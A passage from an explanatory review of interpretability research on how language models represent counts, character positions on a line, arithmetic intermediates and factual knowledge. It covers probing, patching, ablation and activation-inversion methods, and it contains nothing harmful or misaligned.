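The first three rows are consistent with the depth explanation, but those models also differ in size and training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in the last row, has the same architecture as Qwen2.5-7B but is far more accurate up to 30 items, so training also matters. Both models fail beyond 30 items.

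In theory, depth is not a general limit on counting either. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) points out that a running counter needs one layer per step only if each token has to wait for the previous token's finished count. Attention can also compare all positions at once, which is how the one-layer models of Behrens and colleagues count. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) instead derives a limit from the size of the embedding relative to the vocabulary.

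The choice of separator can also change how many items a model can count at the same depth. Dai and Fan measured how far 205 models could count identical items before most of their answers became wrong. The median was 50 and the maximum 627. One model could count 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs.

Separators seem to affect the internal count directly. Hasani and colleagues divided lists into groups with vertical bars, then copied the activation of a single item into an otherwise blank counting prompt and let the model answer. The decoded count restarted at each bar. A readout of absolute position would not restart, but a readout of distance from the last bar would give the same result. When the model wrote down each group's count before adding them up, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 11 to 20 items rose from 38% to 95%.

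The depth account and the late-failure account may both be partly right, for lists of different lengths. Dai and Fan extended their probes to lists just beyond each model's limit. In the earliest layer they examined, the predicted count still rose with the true count in all six models, but only by 0.3 to 0.5 per added item in five of them and by 0.06 in the sixth. In the last layer, the predicted count fell as the list grew. The probes gave the exact count no more than 11% of the time at any layer, so for these longer lists the late layers had no exact linear count to pass on.

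## Position within a line of text in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width. A language model predicting such text must predict a newline wherever the next word would not fit. Suppose a document has lines of at most 40 characters, and the current line reads "Four score and seven years ago our". With the space after "our", the line has 35 characters, which leaves room for five more. The next word, "fathers", has seven letters, so it belongs on a new line.

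A person can see at a glance how much room is left on a line, but a model receives only token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has. It also has to infer the line width from earlier lines. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed-weight model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks. They removed all newlines from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

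### From token lengths to a character count

The character count at a token is the number of characters since the last newline, including the token's own. The model's embeddings contain information about token length, so attention heads could in principle add up these lengths.

Attention weights sum to one, but the previous newline offers a way around this, as the start token did in the models of Behrens and colleagues. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simplified head that gives every token since the newline a fixed weight α and leaves the remaining weight on the newline itself. The newline adds nothing to the output, and every other token adds a vector proportional to its number of characters. The output then has a fixed direction and a length proportional to

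α × (characters since the newline)

If α = 0.05 and each of the seven words in the example is one token, their 34 characters (excluding the final space) give 1.7, and the newline keeps a weight of 0.65. After 20 tokens the newline has no weight left, so this head can't count any further.

Haiku's actual heads are cruder, and each supplies only part of the estimate. For about the first four tokens of a line, one first-layer head attends only to the newline, and its output indicates a count of 5 to 20 characters. Once it stops attending to the newline, its output indicates a default count of about 40, or eight tokens of five characters, adjusted down if the tokens it attends to are short and up if they are long. Other heads stop attending to the newline at different distances from it. Five first-layer heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers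 reach 0.97.

### Why the count lies on a curve

After these early layers, a linear probe recovers the count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the count along several directions rather than one. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the averages differ most. Six directions captured 95% of the variance. In these six dimensions, the averages form a curve that twists somewhat like a helix as the count rises.

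The 95% figure applies only to averages. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) warns that averages can line up even when individual tokens don't. In Haiku, individual activations are fairly noisy at this stage, and probes that choose among the 150 counts have a typical error of five characters.

A small calculation shows why a curve separates neighbouring counts better than a straight line. Layer normalisation keeps a model from using very long vectors, so suppose that no vector can be longer than 1. If 150 counts are evenly spaced on a line from −1 to 1, neighbours are 2/149, or about 0.013, apart. A little noise is enough to confuse them. Now place count n at

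v(n) = (cos 2n°, sin 2n°, cos 16n°, sin 16n°) / √2

Every vector has length 1. The first two coordinates trace less than a full circle over 150 counts, while the last two complete one every 22.5 counts. Vectors for neighbouring counts are now 0.198 apart, about 15 times as far as on the line. Vectors for counts 22 apart have almost the same last two coordinates, but the first two keep them 0.54 apart.

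The disadvantage is that similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. The dot product of two of these vectors is 1 for equal counts, about 0 for counts 11 apart and 0.85 for counts 22 apart. Haiku's vectors have a milder version of this rebound, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They show mathematically that ringing results from fitting many points, each similar only to its neighbours, into a few dimensions.

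The researchers first tried probes and patching but made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. They then found the curve with a crosscoder, a type of sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten of its features each respond to a range of character counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so both are active at 50, and their relative strength narrows down the count. The ranges get wider as the count rises.

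Activations rebuilt from these ten features alone follow the curve closely, with slight kinks. Each feature covers a limited stretch of the curve, which *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes as capturing it locally. A researcher who saw only one of these features could easily miss that it belongs to a counter. Gurnee and colleagues had dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and understood how they differed only after testing them on text with known widths.

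### Comparing the count with the width

The model also needs the line width. The activations at each newline token encode the length of the line it ends, so an attention head can compare the count, from the query at the current token, with the width, from the key at the newline.

If the count and the width were each a single number along one direction, the score would be their product. A count of 35 with a width of 40 would then give the same score, 1,400, as a count of 28 with a width of 50, although five characters remain in the first case and 22 in the second.

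When counts lie on a curve, the head can rotate the count's vector before comparing it with the line width. In the sketch above, a head that responds to five remaining characters would rotate the first pair of coordinates by 10° and the second by 80°. This moves v(35) onto v(40), giving a score of 1. If the count is five characters higher or lower, the score falls to 0.58. The same rotation works for any width. For example, it also moves v(45) onto v(50).

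Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that do something very similar, which they call boundary heads. They trained one set of probes for the count and another for the width, then compared the directions of the two sets. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between them peaked at only about 0.25, where count and width were equal. After multiplication by a boundary head's Q and K matrices, the peak rose close to 1 and moved to counts slightly below the width. A random head from the same layer showed almost no pattern.

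A single boundary head can give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but Haiku has several, with different offsets. The outputs of three heads in one layer add up to a curve in roughly two dimensions that separates all the relevant values. Wrapped lines vary in length, and Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width.

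### Newline or next word

The model still has to compare the space left with the length of the next word, which are five and seven in the example. At about 90% of the network's depth, the average activations for the two quantities vary along almost perpendicular directions. With these directions as the axes of a plot, a straight line separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The decision to break is therefore close to linear, although several layers of computation lead up to it.

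Gurnee and colleagues applied the boundary they had derived from the averages to individual tokens in real text. Given one place where a newline came next and one where it didn't, the boundary ranked them correctly 91% of the time (an AUC of 0.91). Some errors occur because the model predicts a different word from the one in the text. The account is also incomplete for words made of several tokens.

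### Changing the count

For a causal test, the researchers used a prompt with lines up to 50 characters wide, whose last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The line has 42 characters, and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model predicts a newline. With atomic number 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. Without changing the text, they edited the count in the activations by subtracting the average activation for a count of 42 and adding the average for another count c, much as Makelov and colleagues edited names. They made this change in three adjacent early layers at "called", with a matching change at "also" to keep the two counts consistent. Varying c changed the newline prediction, even when they edited only the six dimensions that contain the curve. A similar edit to the number of characters remaining, in two dimensions, also changed the prediction.

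This is better evidence of causal use than the studies of repeated words provide for most of their models, although it comes from a single prompt.

In an ablation over more text, Gurnee and colleagues removed the count subspace from a single early layer. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. General damage would have raised the loss on other tokens too, so the subspace seems fairly specific to line breaking.

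### Strings that make the model miscount

The account of the counting heads also led to a prediction about which texts would confuse the model. Gurnee and colleagues examined these heads on other kinds of text and found that some attend to the string "@@" as if it were a newline. This makes sense in listings of changes to source code, where "@@" marks the start of a changed passage and a count may need to begin there.

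They then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning, keeping the line the same length. The heads now attended to "@@" as well as to the previous newline, and the model no longer reliably predicted a line break.

To check whether any odd string would disrupt the newline prediction, the researchers tried 180 pairs of characters. The original probability of a newline was 0.79. Most pairs lowered it moderately, and a newline usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs lowered it much more, and most of these were associated with code or used as separators, such as ">>", "}}" and two vertical bars. The strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

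That correlation could also arise if code symbols made the model less certain that it was reading wrapped prose. But "@@" also caused errors when the model had to choose the shorter of two pieces of text. If the text after "@@" was longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative. This result is expected if the model restarts its count at "@@", and uncertainty about the type of document would not explain it.

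### Replications in open-weight models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these experiments on Haiku. In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky looked for the same representation in open-weight models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the character count. The table gives the layer with the best probe, the probe's R², and the share of variance among that layer's average activations that three PCA directions capture.

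| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three directions | Newlines predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% | not given |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% | 64–75% across Gemma 3 sizes |
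| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% | 12–20% across GPT-2 sizes |

Most of these models have a smooth, ordered curve like Haiku's, but in fewer dimensions. The best layer is also later, and is never one of the first two. T-Tech describes the signal as strongest in early-to-middle layers, though layer 5 of Llama's 32 is quite early.

GPT-2 is weak on every measure. Even its largest version predicts only 19.7% of newlines correctly, compared with 63.8% for the smaller Pythia-410m, so size doesn't explain the weakness. T-Tech suspects the cause is GPT-2's training data, which may have contained less wrapped text.

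As with repeated words, a good probe score doesn't guarantee good performance. The count is slightly easier to decode in Pythia-160m than in Pythia-410m, yet the larger model predicts far more newlines correctly. The Gemma 3 models do well at the task, although the probe for Gemma-3-4B is mediocre.

T-Tech's use of a single line width also means that a probe can't distinguish the number of characters used from the number remaining, because at a width of 150 the two always add up to 150. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by varying the width. In Haiku, features for the number of characters remaining appear about a third of the way through the model, so some of the later peaks in open models might partly reflect that number.

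The shape of the curve alone is not evidence of counting either. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) finds similar loops and ripples in simple word embeddings, where the months of the year form a circle because of how often they occur near each other in text.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) provide better evidence that the mechanism exists in another model in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They found three heads in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track how much of a sentence remains when a prompt asks for a fixed number of words. The same heads work on random strings of equal length. Their keys encode the length of an earlier string, and their queries encode the position in the current one. The keys and queries lie on two aligned curves with the same ringing as in Haiku.

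To test whether the model uses the stored length, Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two strings of 30 to 50 characters followed by a third. They replaced the activations at the end markers of the first two strings with activations from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. This shows that the end markers carry the target length, as newlines seem to do in wrapped text. The study's evidence for the curves themselves is only observational. Two of its three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study.

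### Removing three directions from Llama-3.1-8B

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the curve more directly in an open model. They also found the character count most decodable at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, with an R² of 0.86. They measured how many characters too early the model's first predicted newline came, allowing for the length of the next word. At a width of 150, the average error was 7.6 characters. It rose to 22.5 when they removed from layer 5 the three PCA directions that contain most of the curve. Removing three random directions left the error unchanged.

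The result shows that the model's ability to break lines well depends on something in those three directions. But the random comparison is weak, because three random directions out of 4,096 usually contain very little of an activation, whereas the PCA directions may contain a lot, including information unrelated to the count. A stricter control would remove three directions that contain as much of the activation but don't encode the count.

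Todd and colleagues also removed the three directions their probes used, one trained to predict the count and two trained to predict its sine and cosine. For widths up to 150, this had little effect on the error, even though the count could be decoded from those directions. The model must also be able to get the count from other directions.

To improve the model, they then trained a small set of added weights to move the average activations at layer 5 onto an ideal helix, without training on the model's output. Over all the widths they tested, up to 300, the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the correct output reduced it to 4.6.

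Much of this improvement must come from changes outside the three helix coordinates that the training targeted. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error barely fell, to 12.9. Training towards the same helix in three random directions still reduced it to 10.6.

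## Decodable intermediate values in an arithmetic transformer

In arithmetic, researchers know in advance from a textbook formula which quantities to look for in the activations, and can then test whether the model uses each one. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) applies this approach to small transformers trained to find one digit of a number written in another base. Probes recovered every quantity in the formula, but the positions that produce the answer did not use the intermediate values that probes found earlier in the prompt.

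### One digit in another base

The model receives a number N, a base B and a place D, where D is 0 for the ones place, 1 for the next place to the left, and so on. Take N = 347, B = 12 and D = 1. Since 347 = 2 × 144 + 4 × 12 + 11, its digits in base 12 are 2, 4 and 11, and the answer is 4. The textbook formula is

y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B. By hand, we first compute 12¹ = 12, then 347 / 12 ≈ 28.92, which rounds down to 28. Dividing 28 by 12 leaves a remainder of 4. The candidates are these four values: the power, the quotient, the rounded quotient and the answer itself.

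Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer models from different random starting weights. Each model reads a prompt such as "N347B12D1O" one character at a time and continues it, in this case with "04". The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on number-base pairs absent from training.

### What the probes recovered

The researchers trained linear probes for each candidate at each token and layer. The table gives the best result for each candidate, with layers counted from zero. The place token is the character that gives D. The last column shows how well a linear regression predicts the same value from N, B and D alone.

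| Quantity | In the example | Best location | Probe R² | R² from N, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | 12 | place token, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / Bᴰ | 28.92 | place token, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ | 28 | place token, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B | 4 | first answer digit, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The values peak in the order in which a person would compute them, which suggests that the model may follow the formula.

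### Testing the route to the answer

The place token comes just before the "O" that marks the start of the answer. Each position has access only to itself and earlier positions, so the place token is the only one before the "O" where the model can combine N, B and D. If the model computes the power or the quotient there and uses it, attention has to carry it from the place token to the output positions.

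Darade and Thorat first blocked this attention in some of the layers. Accuracy was 99.75% when they blocked it in layers 4 to 9, 91.04% for layers 2 to 9, and 35.06% for layers 1 to 9. Attention in layer 1 reads the vector that layer 0 produced, so the output positions depend mostly on very early information from the place token. That information could still include the quotient, which the probes could already decode well in early layers.

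The researchers got clearer evidence from patching. They chose a donor prompt that differed from the original in only one of N, B and D and had a different answer. In every layer, they replaced the place token's keys and values with the donor's for the output positions only, and left everything else unchanged.

For the example above, we can calculate what the answer should be if the output positions take the power or the quotient from the place token and everything else from the original prompt. Without patching, the answer is 4.

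| Change in the donor | Answer if the power is used | Answer if the quotient is used | Result over all test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 400 | 4 | 9 | original answer, 100% |
| B = 20 | 5 | 5 | original answer, 100% |
| D = 2 | 2 | 2 | donor's answer, 99.84% |

The rounded and unrounded quotients give the same predictions, so this one intervention tests all three intermediate values. None of them fits the results, because a different base changes both the power and the quotient but never changed the model's answer. The output positions use the place token only to determine which place the prompt specifies.

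There was no separate intervention on the fourth candidate, the answer, which the probes decoded best at the output itself.

### Late combination

Darade and Thorat conclude that N, B and D reach the output positions by mostly separate routes and that the model combines them there. To check this, they searched for a small set of attention connections that would be enough for the task. With about 20% of the candidate connections, the models still answered 93.40% of the test prompts correctly. The three models had nearly the same routes, and these routes did not combine the three inputs before the output positions. (The addition circuit described earlier also collects its digits at the position that produces the answer.)

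The paper's title slightly overstates its evidence. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine their inputs, so those positions might still compute a power and a quotient of their own. They acknowledge this and limit their claim to the routes they tested.

### Why an unused value can be decodable

One reason is that the value may correlate with the inputs. For example, Bᴰ is always 1 when D is 0, so a probe that can decode D can partly predict the power. In this study, the regression on N, B and D shows that these simple correlations account for only part of the probes' success.

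A probe can also compute an intermediate value itself instead of reading one that the network has computed. Darade and Thorat ran the same probes on networks with their initial random weights and could still decode the intermediate values fairly well, in some cases nearly as well as after training. An untrained network mixes its inputs in many arbitrary ways, and a probe can learn a weighted sum of these mixtures that approximates the target.

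The probe data contained only ten bases, and so only a few dozen combinations of base and place, while each probe had 384 weights. The researchers split the examples at random for cross-validation, so most combinations would occur in both the training and test portions. A probe could therefore score well on Bᴰ by learning one number for each combination, which makes the perfect R² less impressive.

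Darade and Thorat suggest another reason. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so an MLP that learns to combine N, B and D at the output may produce similar combinations at the place token, even though nothing later uses them.

### Random labels

A control task with random labels would directly test for such memorisation. In the base task, a researcher could assign a random number to each combination of base and place and train the probe to predict it. If the probe predicted these numbers as well as it predicted Bᴰ, its score on Bᴰ would be poor evidence that the model had computed a power.

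Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, to predict the part of speech of each word. For the control, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the second probe learned the random tags nearly as well as the real ones, its slightly higher score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

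Later work found problems with this control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random labels drops substantially when the language model's weights are random, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation leads to a correct answer. Since the probes might detect only the activation's position in the text, the control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls.

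### Removing the property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a model that predicts words from the context on both sides, uses a property. They deleted the property from the activations and measured what the model could no longer do. To delete it, they trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until one did no better than always guessing the most common label.

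Probes of BERT were 85.1% accurate at telling whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. When Elazar and colleagues removed this information from the last layer, BERT's word-prediction accuracy rose slightly, from 94.00% to 94.21%. Removing part-of-speech information lowered it from 94.12% to 61.92%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which removal from the last layer can't test.

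Removing directions can also cause general damage, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions for comparison. For part of speech, random removal lowered accuracy only to 89.65%. But it did almost as much damage as the method itself when the property was a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence, such as subject or object. The method removed 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions in that case, and accuracy fell to 7.05%, against 12.31% with random removal.

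Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that random removal was the more harmful of the two for this property. They then removed only one direction for each of the 41 relations, based on that relation's average activation. Accuracy fell to 79.49%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 93.98%. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but much of the original drop in accuracy came from damage to other information.

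### Tests in current use

Removal is now one of several causal tests. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues recommend that probing studies use control tasks and the simplest adequate probe, then use removal or patching to check whether the model uses the decoded information. Removal tests whether the model needs the information, while patching tests whether changing it is enough to change the answer.

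*Decodability is Not Causality*, the comparison of feature ablations mentioned earlier, used a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from Gemma-2-9B's activations. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features.

Another common test is distributed alignment search, which *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses to study how models choose pronouns. It looks for the part of an activation that carries a variable by training on the results of interventions:

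1. Multiply the activations from an original and a donor prompt by a learned rotation matrix R.
2. Replace the first k coordinates of the original with those of the donor.
3. Rotate back and let the model finish.

Training adjusts R so that, after the swap, the model gives the answer the proposed algorithm predicts. In the base example, if the k coordinates carry the rounded quotient, replacing 28 with 33 should change the answer from 4 to 9. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

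Like a powerful probe, a powerful enough nonlinear map can itself perform the computation that this test attributes to the model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the rotation with flexible nonlinear maps and reached 100% accuracy on the Mary-and-John task with randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task. The test is therefore informative only if the researcher restricts the map, usually to a rotation, and a rotation may miss variables that the model encodes nonlinearly.

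### A probe that misses the answer

A failed probe can be just as misleading. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small four-layer transformers to add numbers. In one version, every number up to 999 was a single token, so the model had to produce a sum such as 578 in one step. The five models they probed got 85.3% of sums right on average. For the sums they got right, the last-layer vector at the equals sign must determine all three digits of the answer, because the model computes its output from that vector alone.

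A circular probe, however, failed to recover the digits. It spaces the ten digits evenly around a circle, maps the activation to a point in two dimensions, and chooses the digit with the nearest angle. Such probes work well when a model represents digits in a cycle, so that 9 is next to 0. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that these models encode the digits in some other format.

Their linear probes recovered the digits better but were weak on the ones digit, and probes with a hidden layer did considerably better. The models also made errors most often in the ones digit, which may explain part of the weakness. Another possible reason is that the models compute a separate logit for each number and pick the highest. A hundred numbers have 5 as their ones digit, but a linear probe has only one score for "5", and there may be no single weighted sum of the activations that is high for all hundred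 and low for the rest.

However, the more flexible probe isn't always the better choice. In another version, the model received whole numbers but produced the sum one digit at a time, starting with the ones digit. Probes with a hidden layer could partly predict the later digits from the model's middle layers, but not from its last layer. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that these probes were doing some of the addition themselves, since linear probes could not predict the later digits from the middle layers.

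## Knowledge about a subject in GPT-2 XL and larger models

A language model that completes "LGA 775 is created by" with "Intel" must get the answer from its weights, because the prompt doesn't mention Intel. (LGA 775 is a socket that connects a processor to a computer's main board.) Researchers call this task factual recall and describe each fact as a subject, a relation and an attribute, here LGA 775, "is created by" and Intel. In principle, inversion is well suited to studying factual recall, because it can show whether prompts about different Intel products give nearly the same vector.

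### From the subject to the end of the prompt

Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced this process in GPT-2 XL, the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Huang and colleagues summarise their account in three steps:

1. Early and middle MLP layers add information about the subject to the residual stream at its last token, "75".
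2. Early attention layers bring information about the relation to the last token of the prompt, "by".
3. In the upper layers, attention moves the attribute from "75" to "by", where the model predicts the next word.

The subject's last token matters because it is the first position with access to the whole name. A token such as "75" could, on its own, belong to a price or a year. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the model has to identify the person before it can retrieve "basketball".

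Geva and colleagues also found evidence that the third step depends on the relation, so that attention extracts only the attribute needed to complete the prompt.

### Reading 25 heads in GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues used InversionView on 25 attention heads in the upper half of the model, layers 24 to 47. To choose them, they took about 1,000 facts that the model knows and estimated how much each head contributes at the last token of the prompt. Let y be the residual stream after an attention layer, and let z be one of the vectors that add up to it, such as a head's output. Then

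proximity(z) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

where ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. A head's importance is its proximity divided by the total for all the vectors in the sum. The researchers kept the heads whose importance most often exceeded 0.02.

Huang and colleagues also needed a larger inversion decoder. If a vector encodes "Czech", its ε-preimage (the inputs with nearly the same activation) should contain many Czech subjects, and a decoder can only generate them if it has learned about them. They started from GPT-2 Medium, which already had some of this knowledge, and trained it on 32 million examples from factual statements and general text. They left out sentences on which a head attended mostly to the start token, because heads in upper layers often do this when they have no information to add.

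Even so, only 36% of the decoder's samples fell within the threshold, a cosine distance of 0.25, which allows an angle of 41° between the two vectors. The threshold in the Mary-and-John task was 0.1, or 26°, but the researchers loosened it here because the decoder often produced too few varied samples at 0.1. Sometimes there may be no close matches. For example, a vector that encodes "related to Amazon and to audio" fits few subjects in the dataset besides Audible.com and Amazon Music. In other cases the decoder may have missed close matches that exist.

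The table shows what the samples had in common for four activations.

| Head | Shared by the samples | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 29.9 | a Czech subject | "Czech", "Prague", "Bohem…" |
| 35.19 | a Philippine subject | Cebu (a city), Enrile (a municipality and surname), GMA (a broadcaster) |
| 29.9, on another prompt | the name Nokia | Nokia |
| 24.24 | the relation | "developed by" |

The Philippine samples are the most interesting because they have no words in common. The model must have learned in training that Cebu and GMA are related, so the head's output contains knowledge from the weights, not just a copy of the prompt. Two other preimages consisted of computer hardware and island countries.

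The labels are less certain than the grouping. "Philippine" is a person's summary of a few samples, and the threshold is loose enough that the vector might encode something broader, such as Southeast Asia. Measuring the distance for an Indonesian or Malaysian city would help settle this.

### Do the heads retrieve what the prompt asks for?

Six of the 25 heads almost always encoded only the relation, and five almost always encoded the subject. What the rest encoded varied with the prompt. The subject heads mostly moved the subject's best-known attribute, whether or not it was relevant to the prompt. On a prompt about who owned something, one head encoded that the subject was related to audio. Another head encoded "soccer", which was the right answer, but the closest sample in its preimage was about what language the person speaks. For the economist Joseph Schumpeter, one head encoded his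 profession and another his language or nationality.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that attention extracts only the requested attribute. Huang and colleagues think it fits better with the additive account that Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda proposed in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024). Suppose subject heads add 3 to the logits of "chip", "hardware" and "Intel", while relation heads add 3 to the logits of "Apple", "Nintendo" and "Intel". "Intel" then gets 6 and the others get 3, although no head has combined the subject with the relation.

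The additive account could also explain what Geva and colleagues saw, because they examined the output of whole attention layers, which sums the contributions of different heads. But Huang and colleagues read only 25 of the 600 heads in the upper half, so other heads may well retrieve the specific attribute.

### A preimage that revealed an error

In one case, the preimage pointed to a mistake. A head's samples were all related to Canada and included York University, in Toronto. The preimage correctly excluded the University of York, in England, but included "U of York".

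Huang and colleagues then gave the model the prompt "U of York is located in". Its twelve most likely next tokens included "Toronto" and "Canada" but not "England". With the full name, "University of York", the top twelve included "Yorkshire" and "England". The model seems to confuse the two universities only when the name is abbreviated. Someone who recovered just the words "U of York" from the activation would probably have assumed the university was in England, so here inversion found what the model had learned rather than what is true. Huang and colleagues report only one such case, so it's unclear how often a preimage would predict an error.

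They call their results on factual recall preliminary, and they did not patch or ablate any of the 25 heads. Their main evidence is that the same information often appears when they apply the unembedding matrix to a head's output, which suggests that these heads affect the prediction directly. An easy causal test for the York example would be to replace the head's output for "U of York" with its output for "University of York" and see whether "Toronto" becomes less likely.

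### InverseScope: a different decoder and a numerical score

InversionView's decoder receives the activation as an extra token, which has to compete with the text for attention. Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, gave the activation a route of its own. After each attention layer of the decoder, they inserted a control layer,

control(h, z) = tanh(q · k) v

where h is the decoder's vector at the current position and z is the activation under study. The query q is a linear function of h, while k and v are linear functions of z. The decoder adds the result to h. Because there is no softmax, the text can't crowd out the activation.

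The decoder is GPT-2 small, whatever the target model. Luo and colleagues first trained it on the type of text they wanted to study. They then froze it and trained only the new layers, adding noise to the activations so that the decoder would not memorise one input for each vector. On the Mary-and-John task, this reduced the share of samples outside the threshold from 10.2% to 3.5%, averaged over all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and from 60.5% to 31.7% for the worst head.

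They also replaced the informal reading of samples with a score. A researcher defines a function f that assigns a label to each input, such as the name of the indirect object. The feature consistency rate is the probability that

f(sample) = f(original input)

averaged over many activations. For the indirect object, the five heads with the highest rates were exactly the three name movers and two negative name movers in the circuit of Wang and colleagues. The rate needs a baseline, though. The two names can come in only two orders, so samples that had nothing to do with the activation would still agree on the order about half the time.

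For a test closer to factual recall, Luo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "People in Paris usually speak". At every layer they compared, InverseScope identified the attribute better than sparse autoencoders did. The correct label for this prompt is "language" rather than "French", so the test measures whether the decoder can recover the relation, which is in the prompt, but not whether it can recover the fact.

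Their findings on translation have better causal support. Given "mile → mile, cup → coupe, fact → fait, lead →", a model should continue with "plomb", the French word for the metal. The researchers patched the activation at the end of this prompt into a run on "black →". The output should be "noir" if the activation carries the task and "plomb" if it carries the finished answer. In Gemma-2-2B, "noir"-type answers appeared only when they patched a narrow range of middle layers. InverseScope plausibly explains this by showing that the outputs of attention layers 13 to 15 encoded the translation task but not yet the word to translate, which became recoverable from layer 16 on.

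In 2025 the method worked on models with up to 7 billion parameters, but only for inputs of a few dozen tokens. The July 2026 revision of *InverseScope* extends it to models of up to 14 billion parameters and to inputs unlike the training text.

### Generating text for any direction

Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering all produce directions in activation space that no single input gave rise to, so there is no original text to reconstruct. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a model to write text that activates a given direction v as strongly as possible. The score of a text x is

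s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, h(t))

where h(t) is the target model's activation at token t of x.

The generator starts as a copy of the target model, Qwen3.6-27B, whose activations are read at layer 42. It first learns from activations paired with the text before them, and from sparse autoencoder directions paired with the texts that activate them most. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for texts with a high score, without needing labels or original texts. The reward comes from the target model's own activations, so a researcher can check every result by running the text through that model.

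De Schamphelaere and colleagues evaluated the generator by measuring the cosine similarity between the activations of its texts and those of unseen passages. They first subtracted the average activation from both, because all activations share a large component that makes them look similar. A single generated text reached a similarity of 0.80 and the best of 64 reached 0.87, while searching 10 million tokens of existing text reached only 0.60. The generator was trained only on English web text, but it beat searches of 10 million tokens in the relevant language or field in 12 of 21 cases, which included other languages, programming languages and mathematics.

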